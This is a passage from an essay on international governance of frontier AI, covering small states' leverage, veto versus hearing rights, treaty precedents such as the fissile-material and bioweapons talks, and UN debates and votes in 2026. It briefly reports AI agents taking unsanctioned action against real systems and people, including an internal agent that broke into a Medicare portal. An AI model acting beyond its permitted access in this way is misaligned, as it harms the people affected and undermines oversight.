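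China had the strongest position in minerals in 2026. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A frontier state therefore holds much of the leverage from minerals. Among non-frontier states, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has capped its 2026 cobalt exports to raise the price, which shows that a poor country can restrict supply. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and a mining country that withheld it for the sake of AI safety would run short of money long before any developer had to cancel a training run.

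Chipmaking equipment has more effect on what a frontier state can build. Miller (2026), in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, an Arabic-language column on the chip war, writes that China depends entirely on foreign companies for this equipment, above all the Dutch company ASML. He says tighter restrictions have kept SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, from expanding as fast as the country's largest maker of memory chips. But the Dutch government introduced its export limits under American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The government would find it much harder to limit exports to the factories that supply American developers.

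Countries can also bargain over sites for data centres. Miller thinks Chinese companies may get half their computing power or more from data centres abroad and smuggled chips. A host country could make incident reporting a condition of the building permit, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and to examine chip exports to several countries more closely. This affected data centres in other countries without their governments having to agree, and the US can also stop further shipments of chips to them.

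The states with the most leverage are therefore mostly rich, and many are American allies that would hesitate to use it against the United States. Malawi has little leverage beyond its ability to grant or refuse permission to deploy AI there. It would gain most from pressure by larger states, if their demands also protected Malawians.

### Can the middle powers act together?

Diplomats often call countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil middle powers, though the term has no agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues use it for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how people use and regulate frontier models.

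The case for acting together rests largely on countries' combined market size. Suppose a thorough outside test would cost a developer $2 billion in delays, and that each of twenty countries brings it $500 million in profit. If one country demanded the test, the developer would leave that country, because it would lose less by leaving than by doing the test. If five countries demanded it, the developer would do the test rather than lose $2.5 billion in profit. The other fifteen countries would also get a safer model, without having demanded the test.

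This is also why such groups are hard to form. Each country would prefer the others to make the demand, and if Washington threatened tariffs on those that joined, staying out would look even better. The Tribune argues that competition between the United States and China gives countries like India more leverage, because neither wants to lose customers to the other. That's true of prices, but on safety the rival might win those customers by offering a model with no outside test.

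The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks advocates of middle-power regulation misjudge what these states can achieve. As Schwab and colleagues report his argument, the EU's AI law has faltered, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements can't bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign rules for technology companies used to work partly because they attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. Leicht calls the pursuit of AI sovereignty a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should concentrate on how people deploy the models.

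Another critic, Gideon Rachman, warns in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expect meaningful coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Waiting for a crisis before coordinating would be reasonable if the crisis were like the Medicare breach, but terrible if it were a pandemic.

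The study's own figures partly support Leicht. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI to make a virus, for example, can't be enforced against anyone until someone tries to make one. The middle powers also disagree among themselves, since India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not join a September appeal for controls on frontier models.

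But a count of provisions doesn't measure what these governments could do if they tried harder. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. For example, a group of countries could require every company that sells AI there to report serious incidents on the same form. They could do this without an American signature, and could share the information with countries too small to demand it. Leicht may well be right that a treaty binding the United States is out of reach for now. But if states followed his advice and regulated only deployment, they would do little about dangers that begin inside a laboratory abroad.

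### What a small state would need to know

Even a state with strong leverage would need to know what to ask for. Testing a frontier model takes specialised staff, a lot of computing power and usually the developer's cooperation, but judging someone else's test takes much less.

Suppose a developer announces that its model refused all 1,000 requests for help with making a virus. A model that complies once in every 333 attempts would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test, and it would comply about 300 times if real users made 100,000 such attempts. A delegate with a good statistician could ask how the developer had ruled out that failure rate, who wrote the requests, and whether anyone had kept trying for a week.

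A small state could manage this with perhaps half a dozen people who between them understood machine learning, biology, cybersecurity and statistics. They would also need to know their country's weak points, such as which hospitals share a power supply, because a developer's staff can't be expected to know them.

Small states would do better to share an institute for testing AI. If an institute with 60 staff cost $15 million a year, Barbados could hardly justify it alone, but fifteen Caribbean governments could share one for $1 million each. They could also learn from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which some middle powers already work on testing.

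The institute would need access to models before release and to records of incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Schwab and colleagues also found that almost every evaluation body in their sample had no power to act on its findings. An institute that discovers a dangerous flaw but can only write to the company cannot make the company fix it. Its government should at least be able to suspend the model at home and demand a public answer. If the flaw is too dangerous to publish, the institute should be free to send the evidence to governments with more power to act.

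## The objection that inclusion gives states the power to obstruct

Suppose a Caribbean testing institute found a flaw in a frontier model, and Barbados asked Washington to hear the evidence before the release. An official in Washington might worry that Barbados has too much influence. If Barbados can ask for a week's delay, so can 190 other governments, and some of them will want something in return for ending the discussion. An American negotiator trying to settle an urgent safety rule with China could end up bargaining over unrelated matters, such as fishing rights.

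This is a good objection to giving every state a veto or requiring consensus, which amounts to the same thing. But a right to be heard involves neither. Whoever decides whether to release a model has to listen to a state such as Barbados, look at its evidence and reply, but may then release the model anyway. Similarly, the Lake Lanoux tribunal held that France had to consult Spain but didn't need its agreement.

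### Does a voice turn into a veto?

The official could reply that the right to speak can rarely be separated from the power to block in practice. Diplomats often prefer consensus even where the rules allow a vote, because a government that has lost a vote is less likely to cooperate afterwards. When a chair wants everyone's agreement, any government allowed to speak can withhold it. The chair in Cancún overruled Bolivia, but many chairs would rather soften a sentence than overrule a government. The same could happen in the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs can write their summary without approval, but in 2027 they must also consult governments on "common understandings", and a government could argue that an understanding it rejects isn't common.

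Delay can also have much the same effect as a veto. American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones. No commenter can block the rule, but a court can strike it down if the agency ignored a serious objection, so agencies sometimes spend years preparing their answers. An agency can legally skip this process for good cause, such as an emergency.

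So the official's worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to badly run hearings. If a hearing has a closing date, after which the deciders make their decision and record who objected, nobody can delay the decision by talking. Even the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, notorious for deadlock, lets some states speak without giving them a veto. Each of its 65 members can block a decision, but other UN members can apply to attend and speak as observers without that power.

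Keeping most states out doesn't prevent deadlock. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes a UN group of governmental experts on cyber security. The group first met in 2004 and took about a decade to establish that international law applies online. In 2015 it agreed on 11 voluntary norms. The next group, with only 25 members, deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war.

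### What each extra consent costs

In *The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book on the economics of constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. They consider someone who chooses the rule before she knows which decisions will come up. She faces two kinds of cost. External costs are what she expects to lose when others make decisions that harm her. Decision costs are the time, effort and concessions needed to get enough people to agree.

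If K members of a group of N must agree to a decision, a member's total expected cost is C(K) + D(K). The external cost C falls as K rises and reaches zero when K equals N, because she would then block anything that harmed her. The decision cost D rises with K because more people have to be persuaded. Buchanan and Tullock conclude in their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if there were no decision costs. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they add that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered. Sensible rules usually lie between the two. Ten households sharing a building might let any one of them call the lift engineer, but require six to agree to repaint the stairs and all ten to agree to sell the roof.

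A catastrophic risk raises external costs, because a bad decision could kill people who did not consent to it, and this is a reason to require more consents. If the risk is also fast-moving, decision costs rise too, because developers keep training models while delegates argue. Suppose unregulated development carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, and a treaty would remove it. Each year of delay would then mean about 820,000 expected deaths, or roughly 2,200 a day. Even a month-long hearing that held up the treaty would mean about 68,000. In an emergency, then, it would be better to act first and hear objections afterwards.

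The size of the danger therefore doesn't settle how many states must consent. But unanimity has a weakness here that can be easy to miss in Buchanan and Tullock's curve. It brings external costs to zero only if the harm would come from the group's own decisions. The nurse in Lagos is in danger from what a company may do while governments decide nothing. If Nigeria had a veto over a safety treaty, it could block a treaty that harmed her, but it couldn't stop the company. She would suffer the full harm of the delay and get little of the protection that unanimity is supposed to provide.

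### 193 signatures

Suppose each of the UN's 193 members would accept a treaty with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is then p¹⁹³.

| Whose consent the agreement needs | Chance that each agrees | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 193 states | 99% | 14% |
| 193 states | 99.9% | 82% |
| Two frontier states | 50% | 25% |
| Two frontier states and 191 others | 50% for the two, 99% for the rest | 4% |

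If a treaty needs all 193 governments to agree, and each is independently 99% likely to do so, it will fail about six times out of seven. A pact between two governments that are each 50% likely to agree has a better chance of success, at 25%. To match that, each of the 193 would have to be about 99.3% likely to agree.

The last row is the most relevant to frontier AI, because a universal treaty would still need the two reluctant governments. Giving the other 191 a veto cuts the chance of agreement from 25% to under 4%, while giving them only a hearing leaves it at 25% unless they persuade someone in the US or Chinese government.

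States don't decide independently, though. Governments follow their allies, negotiate in blocs and react to the same news. If the 193 states decided as ten solid blocs, each 99% likely to agree, the chance of unanimity would be about 90%. Negotiators also rewrite a text until the last objector gives in, so real talks succeed more often than in these calculations, but with weaker results. Sometimes talks fail even after the text has been weakened. At the May 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, delegates removed, among much else, a call for the United States and Russia to start negotiating new limits on their arsenals, and still failed to agree. It was the third review in a row to fail, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

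A government can also become less likely to sign an agreement once all the others have signed, because it knows that its signature is worth more than any of theirs were.

### Pakistan and the material for bombs

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make them explode. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate in 1995, but negotiations never began. The proposed treaty was still among the Conference's long-standing items when Pakistan took over the rotating presidency in 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency*.

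Pakistan has been the best-known obstacle, but it wasn't the first. IDSA's *Pakistan Will Oppose the Fissile Materials Cut-Off Treaty*, from an Indian research institute, recounts that for 12 years after 1996 the major powers couldn't agree on what the Conference should discuss. China and Russia wanted a treaty on weapons in space. The United States opposed that and wanted the treaty on fissile material. In May 2009 all the members accepted a work plan that covered both, but Pakistan then changed its mind and kept the work from starting.

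Pakistan objected that the treaty would ban new production of fissile material but leave existing stocks alone. IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), from an international panel that tracks these materials, estimated that India had 0.57 tons of plutonium for weapons and Pakistan 0.17 tons. India had about 5 more tons from power reactors outside international inspection. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual restrictions. Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, argued that India could now burn imported fuel in its power stations and save its own for bombs.

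Pakistan's disadvantage was smaller than the plutonium figures suggest, since it also had about 3 tons of weapon-grade uranium and roughly as many warheads as India. But it still had a lot at stake, because it had fought several wars with India and thought the treaty would leave it permanently weaker.

If anything, Pakistan makes the official's complaint in reverse. Explaining a vote in 2025, it said that the treaty's main advocates were the few states for which it would be a "cost-free endeavour". This was a fair point about the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which already had large stocks of the material and had all announced by 1996 that they had stopped making it for weapons. The states with the least to lose were pushing for the rule while a state with a lot to lose blocked it, much as in the imaginary vote on an AI pause.

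The members were arguing only about whether to begin negotiations. Germany's ambassador said that Pakistan could raise all its points once they started, according to a meeting summary from UN Geneva (2010). The American ambassador, Laura Kennedy, added that the consensus rule would protect Pakistan during the talks, as The Express Tribune's *US hopes Pakistan will join fissile material talks* (2010) reports. Akram called this an invitation to walk down a blind alley in the dark. He had some reason to be wary, because being the only state to reject a finished treaty would be much more embarrassing than objecting to an agenda. But by using its veto before negotiations began, Pakistan kept 64 other members from having a voice in negotiations on the subject in the forum set up for it.

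### The inspections that Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. By 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise. On 25 July that year the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

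USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. He argued that almost any sizeable biology laboratory could make weapons, and that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would see a small sample of them, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might take commercial secrets. Mahley also said that the United States had the largest biodefence programme any participant had described, and so had more national security interests at risk than anyone else.

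Like Pakistan, the United States blocked an agreement because it thought it had too much to lose. Frontier developers could make a similar case against inspectors who might leak the design of a model. But a large stake didn't make refusal inevitable. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had worked on the issue in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's government would have embraced the protocol. An official close to the talks told them that no other country had withheld its support. Most delegations saw no point in going on. The delegations couldn't agree on a report of what had happened, because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States.

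Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. The 1994 negotiating mandate needed consensus, so each group of states added its own demands to it. Russia wanted precise definitions of terms such as "biological agent", which Ward suspects were meant to protect an illegal weapons programme. Developing countries wanted technical assistance. One of their proposals would have cut random visits to laboratories, possibly to zero, whenever requests for assistance visits ran above plan. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an attempt to abolish the export controls that Western countries used to keep dangerous equipment from suspected weapons programmes. Ward expected these states to hold up the protocol until they got what they wanted.

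Ward also says that many of the developing countries' delegations were indifferent to the problem of biological weapons. This is the best evidence in either case for the official's fear that states with little at stake will obstruct. But Ward clearly sympathizes with the Western side, and the demand for help was predictable because the 1972 convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. Also, no state could have blocked the protocol until its demands were met if the rules had let a large majority adopt it.

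### What happens if nobody agrees

A veto protects whoever prefers what happens when no decision is reached. Companies in most countries may currently train a frontier model unless a government has prohibited it, so a veto over new international rules protects developers. If companies instead needed international approval to train such a model, a veto over approvals would protect the people who wanted them to wait.

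Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a default of the second kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Their draft limits how many basic calculations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a million billion billion) would be illegal. Training with between a hundredth of that number and the limit would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. Smaller projects would need no permission.

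An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could amend the agreement only by consensus, so the two countries could lift the limits together but not alone. Nigeria could recommend an amendment, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. It could also attend a review conference every three years and join the Council's debates if invited. The nurse in Lagos would be protected from a reckless American government as long as China's was cautious, and vice versa. If both became reckless, her government could object but not stop them from lifting the limits.

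Some of the smaller provisions favour the less cautious of the two. In an emergency the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so a single member could restore the looser limits by withholding its approval. The technical body could also exempt projects it considered safe, even some above the main limit, and the training could go ahead unless a Council member vetoed the exemption.

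Scher and colleagues want few vetoes because the agreement may have to change quickly, which is Buchanan and Tullock's point about decision costs. They also think other powerful states might join the Council. Suppose each state with a veto would approve half of dangerous models and refuse a tenth of safe ones, independently of the others.

| States that must approve | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Chance that they block a safe model |
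|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 193 | Practically none | Practically certain |

The first few extra vetoes remove most of the danger, and nearly all that further vetoes do is block safe models. Blocking those could also do harm. If a safe model would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths, each year without it would mean about 600,000 more deaths. So even under a cautious default, there is a reasonable case for giving a veto to a few more states, perhaps including one that hosts no frontier developer, but not to all 193.

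A state outside the Council would still have a stronger claim to a hearing under this draft than it has now. The limits would bind Nigeria if it joined. If it stayed out, members would refuse to sell it AI chips and might, as a last resort, bomb a data centre on its territory that they thought was being used to build superintelligence. The all-subjected principle would probably give the nurse a say here, although it gave her none in a Californian company's training run.

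None of this is close to happening. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet, and replacing the present default with the one they propose would itself require American and Chinese consent.

### The price of the last signature

A state whose consent is essential can ask for payment, a tactic economists call holding out. Suppose a safety treaty would be worth $100 billion to the world and all 193 states had to sign it. If each asked for just 1% of the gain, together they would demand $193 billion and the treaty would fail, although everyone could have benefited. If only two thirds had to sign, negotiators could ignore any state that asked for too much and seek another's signature.

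Paying a reluctant state is sometimes justified. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer ones. Both countries were about to make many refrigerators, so the money bought a real reduction in harm. Parties to the protocol can also tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them.

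Paying Barbados to sign a treaty on testing frontier models would achieve much less, because Barbados hosts no frontier developer. It could demand a high price for its signature only if the rules made that signature necessary. If Barbados had a voice but no veto, it could still ask for money to train experts, and other governments could judge that request on its merits.

A concession made to win a state's agreement to a treaty can also undermine the treaty's purpose. In *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again*, Zughni reports Akram's suggestion that an exemption from nuclear export rules, like India's, might meet Pakistan's concern. The exemption would have let Pakistan import nuclear fuel and save its own uranium for weapons, as it accused India of doing. It would not have reduced India's stocks. It might have made the race between the two countries more even, but it could also have added to the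 bomb material that the treaty was meant to limit.

States can also link a decision to an unrelated dispute. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn attributes the failure of the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely to American opposition to a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. It blames the 2022 failure mainly on Russia, which objected to mentions of the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Both disputes were relevant to nuclear safety, but each stopped nearly 200 countries from agreeing on anything else. In talks on AI, governments could just as easily bring in tariffs, Taiwan or chip exports. Keeping small states out wouldn't prevent this, since the United States and China discussed AI as part of trade consultations in September 2026.

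### Vetoes that no rule confers

In 2001 the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention could in principle have finished the protocol without the United States. Most were unwilling to, presumably because inspections that left out the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less. Pakistan also had power that didn't come from the consensus rule. The Express Tribune's *UN conference on disarmament* (2011) reports that when other countries considered moving the fissile-material talks out of the Conference, Pakistan said it would boycott them, so a treaty made elsewhere would not have limited its production of fissile material.

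The two main frontier states already have this kind of veto over AI. The Indian Express column argues that no regime for the most capable systems can succeed without China, the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. It also says that the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has rejected any centralised international control. The official in Washington is therefore worried about the wrong states. His own government is best placed to obstruct an agreement on frontier AI, followed by China's, and both would keep that power even if no other country took part.

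This is a reason to give no state, including the frontier states, a formal veto in any forum open to all states. It doesn't justify adding 191 more vetoes, which would make agreement even less likely. If a large majority could adopt a rule on incident reporting, the United States could refuse to apply it to American laboratories. But it would have to refuse openly, and other states could still apply the rule to any company that wanted to sell to them. Under consensus, a single American objection could stop the forum from adopting the rule.

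## What states asked for and how they voted in 2026

The case for hearing states exposed to catastrophic AI risk assumes, at least in part, that they would use a hearing to ask for more safety. Nigeria had a chance to do so on 24 September 2026, when Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered the president's statement to the UN General Assembly. Instead, he played down the danger to Nigerians, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," as Jahangir and Hendrix report. He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but he also listed its possible benefits for health care, schools and farms.

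If most governments did the same, hearing them might not make frontier AI safer. It could even increase the danger if a majority pressed developers to spread powerful models faster. The speeches and votes of 2026 are the first substantial evidence on this.

### What governments asked for in September

Until recently, AI hardly came up in the Assembly's annual debate. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the 2026 debate, said that 128 delegations raised it that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety* that 135 countries had mentioned AI, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. By either count, about two thirds of the UN's members raised the subject, and on Gill's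 figures most of the increase came between 2025 and 2026. He links the increase to incidents in which AI models broke into websites.

These totals include every delegation that mentioned AI, for reasons ranging from fear of extinction to wanting a data centre. The passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected give a clearer picture of what governments wanted. Six of the seven positions below come from the Assembly, and Pakistan's comes from the Security Council in the same week.

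| State | Main request | What its representative argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Common rules | Faster progress towards a UN convention on AI |
| South Africa | A share in making the rules | An African role in setting rules, and more processing of African minerals in Africa |
| DR Congo | Access and a share in making the rules | A fund to build up poorer countries' capacity, and support for the Global Dialogue |
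| Pakistan | Safety and access | Serious attention to calls for a slower pace, as long as a few countries or companies don't use it to control the technology |
| Nigeria | Access | The use of AI in health, education, farming and government |
| India | Freedom to make its own rules | Each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them |
| Argentina | Freedom from rules | No regulation in advance, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives |

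Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from most speeches, so a government listed here under access may also have spoken about safety. Of the seven governments, only Pakistan is quoted speaking directly about the pace of frontier development, and none of the quoted passages mentions mass death or loss of human control.

India wants governments to be free from control by other governments, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants companies to be free from control by governments, including his own. Both positions create difficulties for the nurse. If each nation may shape its own AI industry as it likes, so may the United States, and Nigeria has no standing to comment on a training run in California. Limited liability would make it harder to hold the laboratory responsible for a hacked Barbadian bank, which was the remedy Mottley wanted.

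DR Congo and South Africa both mentioned their minerals, which they could use to bargain. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more of the processing and technology to be in Africa. Neither government is quoted as offering cobalt or platinum in exchange for safety tests. This is understandable, since a processing plant, unlike a safety test in California, would provide jobs within a year.

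Some speakers combined the two concerns. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers, and leave developing countries dependent on other people's technology and rules. An attack on critical systems could become a catastrophe, but he listed that risk alongside ordinary economic worries.

### Why a call for safety can sound like a refusal

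Renata Dwan, who was on the UN team during the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, remembers that when others brought up AI safety, some developing countries asked whether it was a way to keep them from getting the technology. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that they were worried about another nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other parties promised never to build nuclear weapons. In return, they were to get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five were to work towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. A government that remembers this could reasonably suspect that an AI safety treaty would leave the United States and China with the best models and give other countries only promises in return.

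Some proposals would justify the suspicion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, for example, would give the United States and China vetoes and ban the sale of AI chips to outsiders. Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, had this kind of proposal in mind when he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, made both parts of the argument again on 24 November in another Security Council debate. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control and that nobody should ever use AI to target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). He also said that states must not use security measures to block other countries' access to technology, as Haberler's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada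 yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* reports.

Estimates of what poorer countries could gain from AI vary enormously. According to a World Bank report cited by the Straits Times, AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly improved their power supply, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated that, under the right circumstances, AI might add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. That is roughly 0.4% a year, which is worth having but wouldn't change many lives by itself.

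On either estimate, access and safety conflict less than the speeches suggest. A clinic outside Lagos that lacks reliable electricity would gain nothing from next year's frontier model, but it could do a great deal with last year's if it had electricity and an internet connection. A pause in training new frontier models would therefore do it little harm at first. Access and safety do conflict when access means open weights, which let anyone run a model on their own machines. A developer can't recall weights after publication, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. Both a hospital and someone who wanted to make a virus could then run the model cheaply without asking an American company.

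Dwan thinks the suspicion has eased and sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk management. The jump in mentions of AI between 2025 and 2026 fits her impression but can't confirm it.

### The Security Council on 23 September

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the Council's invitation and urged governments to work together to manage frontier AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of DR Congo, told the same session that developing countries should not have to accept standards "that they did not adequately participate in shaping", The Straits Times reports. DR Congo and Pakistan were temporary members of the Council, so they could vote as well as speak.

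The American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposing view would help "some major powers" try to keep their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. CNews takes him to mean the United States, probably correctly.

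China's position was much closer to what the exposed states wanted, but China also gave up less by taking it. A country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in limiting the pace of development, and Trump told the Assembly that week that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. China can also support an equal say for every state at little risk, because it has a veto in the Council and the Assembly can't bind it. Fu may still be right about safety, but for these reasons his speech is poor evidence that Beijing would let Nigeria delay a Chinese model.

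Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The Straits Times. He was the most dismissive speaker in September 2026, although he is the president of a frontier state and has more influence over the danger than anyone else in the hall. The official in Washington had worried that small states with little at stake would treat a grave question lightly. The heads of two of the companies concerned asked for more coordination between governments than their own government was willing to consider.

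### An appeal from Helsinki and Oslo, and an offer from Shanghai

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, it asked for tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards, and a look at whether to create an international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not join.

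Of the proposals governments made that month, the appeal is closest to what one would expect from people exposed to a risk they didn't create. Neither sponsor is a frontier state, and their requests would mostly constrain developers in other countries. But 22 leaders is a small group compared with the 128 delegations that spoke about AI, and the appeal is not binding. Its first request may also be too narrow. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system, so a rule about tests before deployment would not have covered it if "deployment" meant release to the public.

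China had made a different offer a year earlier, in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese diplomats presented the plan at a round table in Shanghai, the proposed headquarters, to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. The group extended beyond China's friends, but attending did not commit any country to joining. China invited interested governments to help work out the arrangements.

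The appeal is mainly about what developers must do before they release a model, while China's plan is mainly about sharing the technology and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. A government that wants cheap models and training for its engineers has an obvious reason to prefer the Chinese plan. But it would be joining a body founded and hosted by a frontier state, and might then find it hard to raise concerns about a Chinese developer.

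The UN tried to bring the two subjects together at the Bridgetown summit in November. Gill told Goldberg that one round table would deal with managing risk and the other with access, inclusion and language. He hoped for practical steps such as comparable tests, common terms and shared reports of serious incidents and near misses. He also wanted to widen the debate beyond frontier models, because a hospital can do harm with an ordinary system that nobody has checked. A wider debate makes AI safety relevant to more governments, but it could also crowd out catastrophic risk, the least familiar danger.

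The Brussels Times reports that on 23 November, in Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to agree by the following year on a joint framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The organisers did not try to negotiate rules there. On 24 November, in New York, member states could not agree on a text supporting existing bodies.

### Seventy-nine to fifty-seven

The General Assembly sends most of its business first to six main committees, each made up of all 193 member states. On 24 November the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

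The draft's 13 points would have the Assembly confirm the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI. They also call for technology transfer, greater capacity in developing countries, digital sovereignty, and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, stressed that the draft opposed a monopoly of AI by a handful of companies and states. None of the provisions reported in the press concerns catastrophic risk.

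States that voted against the draft gave mostly procedural reasons, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before proper discussions had begun. That process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway also voted no.

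Chumakov gave a different account, saying that Russia had removed the most contentious passages after other governments accused it of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported his view that some states' real objections were to putting aid for developing countries first and to any concern about the concentration of technology. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Western countries used pretexts to delay decisions.

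He is probably wrong about the Europeans. In August 2025 the EU joined the consensus on the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue, and closing digital divides was one of that resolution's stated aims. It would be odd for the Europeans to object to the same aim fifteen months later. Russia's sponsorship surely mattered as well, although no delegation gave it as a reason. Several governments that voted no have sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine and would have scrutinized almost anything it drafted.

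The vote didn't divide neatly between Russia's allies and America's, though. Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar voted yes alongside China and Iran, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. Mexico also voted yes, and reminded everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and setting rules for AI. Many governments seem to have voted for that idea with little regard for who had drafted the text.

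Sources disagree on the date of the vote. EconoTimes gives 25 November, the date of the UN's press release, while the Russian mission, quoted by the Russian site 72News, gives the 24th. The 24th is correct, because Sputnik published its report of the vote at 04:49 Universal Time on the 25th, when it was still 11:49 p.m. on the 24th in New York.

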